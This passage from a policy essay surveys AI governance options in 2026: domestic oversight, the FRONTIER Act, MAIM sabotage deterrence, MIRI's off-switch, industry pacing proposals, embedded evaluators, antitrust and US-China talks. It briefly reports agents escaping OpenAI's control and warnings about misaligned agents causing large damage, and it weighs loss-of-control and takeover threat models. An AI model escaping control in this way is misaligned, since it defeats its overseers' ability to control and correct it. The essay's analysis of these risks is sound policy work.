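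Such a body could usefully coordinate the response to a criminal attack or a company's accident. But it can't be expected to check a president, because it reports to him, and its leaders include an official from a department that buys AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so he may also be reluctant to slow a company down.

### When the overseer depends on the actor

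The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would close the gap on internal use by letting the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if any of these posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". That power is well suited to dealing with a careless company. But a president could also abuse it, since the secretary works for him and could threaten a company that refused military work or spare one that cooperated. Prompt court review and a duty to give Congress the evidence would make such abuse harder while still letting the secretary act quickly.

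Export controls have already raised doubts of this kind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, and it reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. These events don't prove that anyone protected Nvidia, but they make it harder to trust that officials will enforce the rules against a company the president favours.

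State laws offer some protection because governors and state courts don't answer to the president. Whether these laws survive depends on how Congress words the FRONTIER Act. The original version would stop states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November to let stronger state laws stand. Lau and colleagues add that her version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

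Industry groups object that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate at which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, suggested that Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while the states keep matters such as fraud and children's safety. This division fits threats from companies and criminals, but it would be a mistake for threats from a president, because it would give the federal government sole charge of risks in which it may itself be the threat actor.

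Forethought wants legislators from all major parties to receive information about AI projects and to have enough technical staff to understand it. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus that plans to investigate incidents through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. Those contacts can decline to talk, but congressional committees can issue subpoenas. Democrats will control the committees from January 2027 while Trump remains president, so for at least two years the committees will have a partisan reason to examine how the executive uses AI. They may lose that reason once one party holds both branches.

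## Agreements among rival companies and states

A national law can slow the developers it covers, but their competitors abroad keep going, and a government that expects this will hesitate to pass one. Rivals could avoid this problem by accepting limits together. The threat the limits are meant to address determines who has to join, who would be tempted to cheat, and what the others would need to check.

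| Main threat | Who has to take part | Who might defect | What the others need to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless developers | All frontier developers | A company close behind the leader | Testing and speed of development inside each company |
| A state seeking dominance | The United States and China | Either government | Secret projects and military uses |
| Terrorists and lone attackers | Developers of capable open-weight models; suppliers of chips and DNA | A developer that wins users by giving models away | Model releases, security of weights, suppliers' customers |
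| A leader seizing power | Legislatures, courts and independent developers | The leader who signed | Whose orders the AI systems follow |
| AI systems out of control | Everyone able to train a dangerous enough model | Anyone who thinks the danger exaggerated | Training and internal use, long before release |

Two governments could settle the question of dominance between themselves, but an agreement to prevent AI takeover could fail because of one careless outsider. Agreements between governments are least useful against a leader who wants more power at home. If two presidents put all advanced chips under state control, they might make terrorism and accidents less likely, but they would also give themselves the exclusive access that Forethought worries about.

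### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can restrain one another without a signed agreement, by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks too dangerous. They also discuss terrorists and uncontrolled AI, but their plan focuses on a state that tries to dominate the others. Such a state would endanger every country if it lost control of its AI, and could overpower its rivals if it kept control.

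Deterrence would work in four steps:

1. Each power watches the others' AI projects, mainly through its intelligence services.
2. It makes clear which developments it would treat as a threat and how it would respond.
3. If a rival goes ahead anyway, it disrupts the project, starting with covert operations that spoil training runs and, if necessary, moving on to physical attacks on data centres.
4. Because every power expects this response, none makes an open bid for dominance.

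Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. They want states to keep it stable by building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside.

Terrorists have no data centres, so threats of sabotage do little to deter them. The second part of the strategy therefore aims to keep dangerous AI away from them. States would track advanced chips, developers would guard their model weights, and AI companies would detect and block malicious users. In the third part, each state would use AI to strengthen its economy and army, and would make more chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan, the centre of AI chip production, would not cut off its supply.

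In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that the deterrent would last, because it requires security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for foreign states to see the developers' progress and sabotage it. In RAND's terms, a developer would have to stop a crime syndicate but not a leading intelligence agency. The planned SL5 standard aims to stop both.

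The deterrent is sensitive to secrecy, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government would gain 10 from a secret project that succeeded and lose 5 from one that a rival sabotaged. The project is worth starting unless the chance of sabotage exceeds two thirds. A rival that notices 90% of such projects and sabotages 80% of those it notices will stop 72% of them, which is enough to deter the government. If better security cuts the share the rival notices to 70%, it will stop only 56%, and the project becomes worth the risk.

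*Superintelligence Strategy* has a partial answer, since a state that opens its data centres to rivals can guard its weights without hiding its progress. Barnett and Scher also accept that visibility is probably high for now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. But a treaty would require much the same openness, so relying on it weakens the plan's main attraction, which was that it needed no treaty.

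It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list setting thresholds among the open-ended problems that technical work alone can't solve. Loss of control is one of the two dangers that the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent, and in July 2026 OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents. Few people would say a foreign state should have bombed a data centre in response, but a state that waits for a much worse incident may act too late.

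### An off switch

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and the actor they fear most is the AI system itself. They regard loss of control, probably followed by human extinction, as the default result of building superintelligence soon. It would matter little to them whether the careful company or the careless one won the race. They compare four ways the world could respond and rate the danger in each:

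| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

In the national project, the US government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. Light-touch regulation is close to the present arrangement. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and they acknowledge that they may have misrepresented other people's plans. Someone who expected alignment to be fairly easy would lower the ratings in the first column and might reach a different ranking.

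In the paper's preferred scenario, governments would build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI everywhere. They would first agree on what the danger is, then monitor large collections of chips, gain the power to evaluate models and enforce limits, and plan for emergencies. If they later had the political will, they would halt frontier development and deployment until researchers could justify continuing, which might take decades. The paper lists about 400 unanswered questions, including which chips inspectors would have to watch during a halt.

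A halt rewards cheating more than a slowdown does. When everyone else has stopped, even a modest secret project can take the lead, and the reward grows as the halt goes on. Barnett and Scher reply to sceptics that building the means to halt AI commits nobody to using it, and that the same monitoring would help against terrorists and military surprises. This is a good argument for starting the work, but it doesn't show that a halt of several decades could survive a determined cheat. Barnett and Scher concede that their scenario is difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy. They also rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as no lower than under light-touch regulation, presumably because a body that can stop AI everywhere would be worth capturing.

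### Slowing down together

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. One copy has 1,171 signatories, and the number later passed 1,200. The statement says each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the same pressure described in the race models.

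The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and its signatories disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government steps in. The large number of signatures is strong evidence that people in the industry are worried, but weaker evidence that they support any particular limit.

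Dario Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on safety can keep up. His immediate fear is of AI systems that companies build too fast. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposes three steps:

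1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, like an employee's, so they can check how it trains and guards its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day, but they may not have been supporting the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do nothing about models in internal use, which caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face.

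Chinese developers could overtake companies that slow down. If the American leaders are nine months ahead and drop to half speed while their Chinese rivals continue at full speed, the rivals catch up after 18 months. By then the leaders are nine months behind where they would otherwise have been. The result is the same at any other reduced speed, because the leaders lose their lead once their total delay equals it. Estimates of that lead run from three to nine months, but Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two.

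His answer is to widen the lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Chinese developers that depend on distillation would also slow down somewhat if the models they learn from improved more slowly. But the chip controls make the second step safer and the third harder. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

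### How many parties could spoil an agreement

A spoiler is a party that can defeat an agreement by staying outside it or secretly breaking it. If five parties each had an independent 5% chance a year of doing so, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did in a given year. With 30 parties, the chance would be 79%. Gul counts three US companies at the very top, which seems manageable, but he also counts dozens of competitive Chinese companies, which may be too many.

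Chips make it easier to count the parties to an agreement. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised processors, few companies design them, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. Five American companies own most of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares chips to uranium. States needed uranium to build a bomb, and other states could watch its suppliers.

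Better methods weaken this comparison, because they reduce the number of chips a given capability requires. Consider a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that, so a 100-day training run would take about 29,000 of them. If the computing power needed for the same performance keeps halving at its past rate, about every eight months, the requirement falls quickly:

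| Year | H100s for the same performance | Approximate power use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 2028 | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |
| 2030 | 450 | 0.6 megawatts |

These are rough calculations, and the trend may not continue. If it does, a university or a well-funded cult could afford a project by 2030 that only a large company or a state could afford in 2026. The frontier will also have advanced, and the number of developers able to reach it may have fallen. An agreement to prevent one state's dominance can focus on those few developers, but an agreement to prevent engineered pandemics has to cover everyone above a fixed level of capability, so the number of possible defectors grows every year.

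### What inspectors could detect

Inspectors could begin with sales records. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends monitoring shipments, keeping inventories of chips, checking that owners really scrap old ones, and updating chips' built-in software so that they report their location. These measures could reveal a warehouse of smuggled processors or a data centre whose chips have disappeared. They work less well for chips sold before the measures began, and they do not cover a country that makes its own chips and keeps no records that other countries can trust.

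That last gap may be growing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China tries to build its own supply. He thinks China is many years behind. Export controls limit how much computing power Chinese developers have today, but they encourage China to build a supply that will never appear in American records.

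Inspectors need to know how a data centre is being used as well as where it is. A training run on 29,000 H100s would occupy less than 2% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors could find the data centre from satellite images and electricity bills, but could hardly detect such a small change in its use that way. They would have to examine records of what the chips were doing, or ask the people who ran them.

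A limit on training runs would miss other ways to make models more capable, such as better tools or more computing power per answer. Checks on computing power are therefore most reliable against a large secret training run. They are least reliable when a company has declared all its chips and steadily improves its models, and catching that requires inspectors inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

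Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator could watch training, read incident reports and talk to staff. Apollo does such work itself and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the July breach supports it.

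Anthropic has moved fastest. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by 15 October the company had begun giving a team from METR the kind of access an employee has, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess.

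Accenture is a more awkward choice because Anthropic will pay for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could still do honest work, but a foreign government deciding whether to trust its findings would have good reason to ask about its financial ties to Anthropic.

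OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. The agreements followed a dispute over staff contact with outsiders. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, evaluators learn much of what they know from staff, who will say less if they think talking could get them fired.

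So far these evaluators mainly assess safety. To support a joint slowdown, they would also have to confirm how fast each company was advancing and tell its competitors enough to reassure them without revealing trade secrets. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators may achieve little if their findings do not affect decisions about development. At present a company can end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings. Evaluators in San Francisco also cannot tell Anthropic or OpenAI what a developer in Hangzhou is doing.

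### What antitrust law allows

When rival companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less than competition would give them. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement and that existing exemptions would only partly protect the companies.

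Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued within a week of Amodei's essay, on behalf of paying customers across the country. They argue that the executives' public statements of support for the essay amounted to an illegal deal, and cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of it. The claim may well fail, because expressing support for an essay is very different from making a binding agreement, but it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing specific limits. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, though in Gan's model doing so provides only part of the safety of a common rule.

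*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use it to keep newcomers out (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

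The closest precedent is a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. By analogy, developers could probably warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. The statement is much less reassuring for companies that want to agree on release dates or the pace of development.

Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat an agreement to slow AI development. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, who thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says economists will look first at whether output fell, whatever the companies intended. Companies that share a safety standard can also end up agreeing not to exceed it, as in a European case Clubic describes,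 where carmakers that had worked together on cleaner engines agreed not to go beyond the legal minimum and paid about $1 billion in fines.

The law is therefore most lenient towards cooperation on safety work, which may help least. In Gan's model, a common limit on research reduced the danger far more than extra safety work did. The model rests on an assumed scenario, but if speed is even half as important as it is in the model, companies need a government to set the limit. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying a law, and a legislature can hear from newcomers whom a private agreement might shut out.

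### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations in September 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" where Beijing refers to AI.

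The agenda covers threats that both governments fear from others. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he added in November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Each government can discuss these subjects without admitting that it is a threat itself, which makes them a sensible place to start.

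Governments can use an incident channel to share only what they know. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to warn each other. The Medicare breach shows why reporting rules matter, since neither government could have warned the other about it until OpenAI reported it.

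Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer Chinese version from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

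The pledge addresses a real danger, an automated response to a false alarm, and neither side gives up much by making it. But it would be very hard to verify. An inspector might find a person in the chain of command without learning whether that person would have two hours or ten seconds to consider a decision, and no military is likely to let a rival examine its command software.

The summit did not settle the dispute over chips. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures against Washington's new controls on rented computing. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The announced arrangements consist of talks, warnings and a promise about military decisions, with no limit on training and no inspections. Trump and Xi are due to meet again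 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to finish negotiating tariff cuts.
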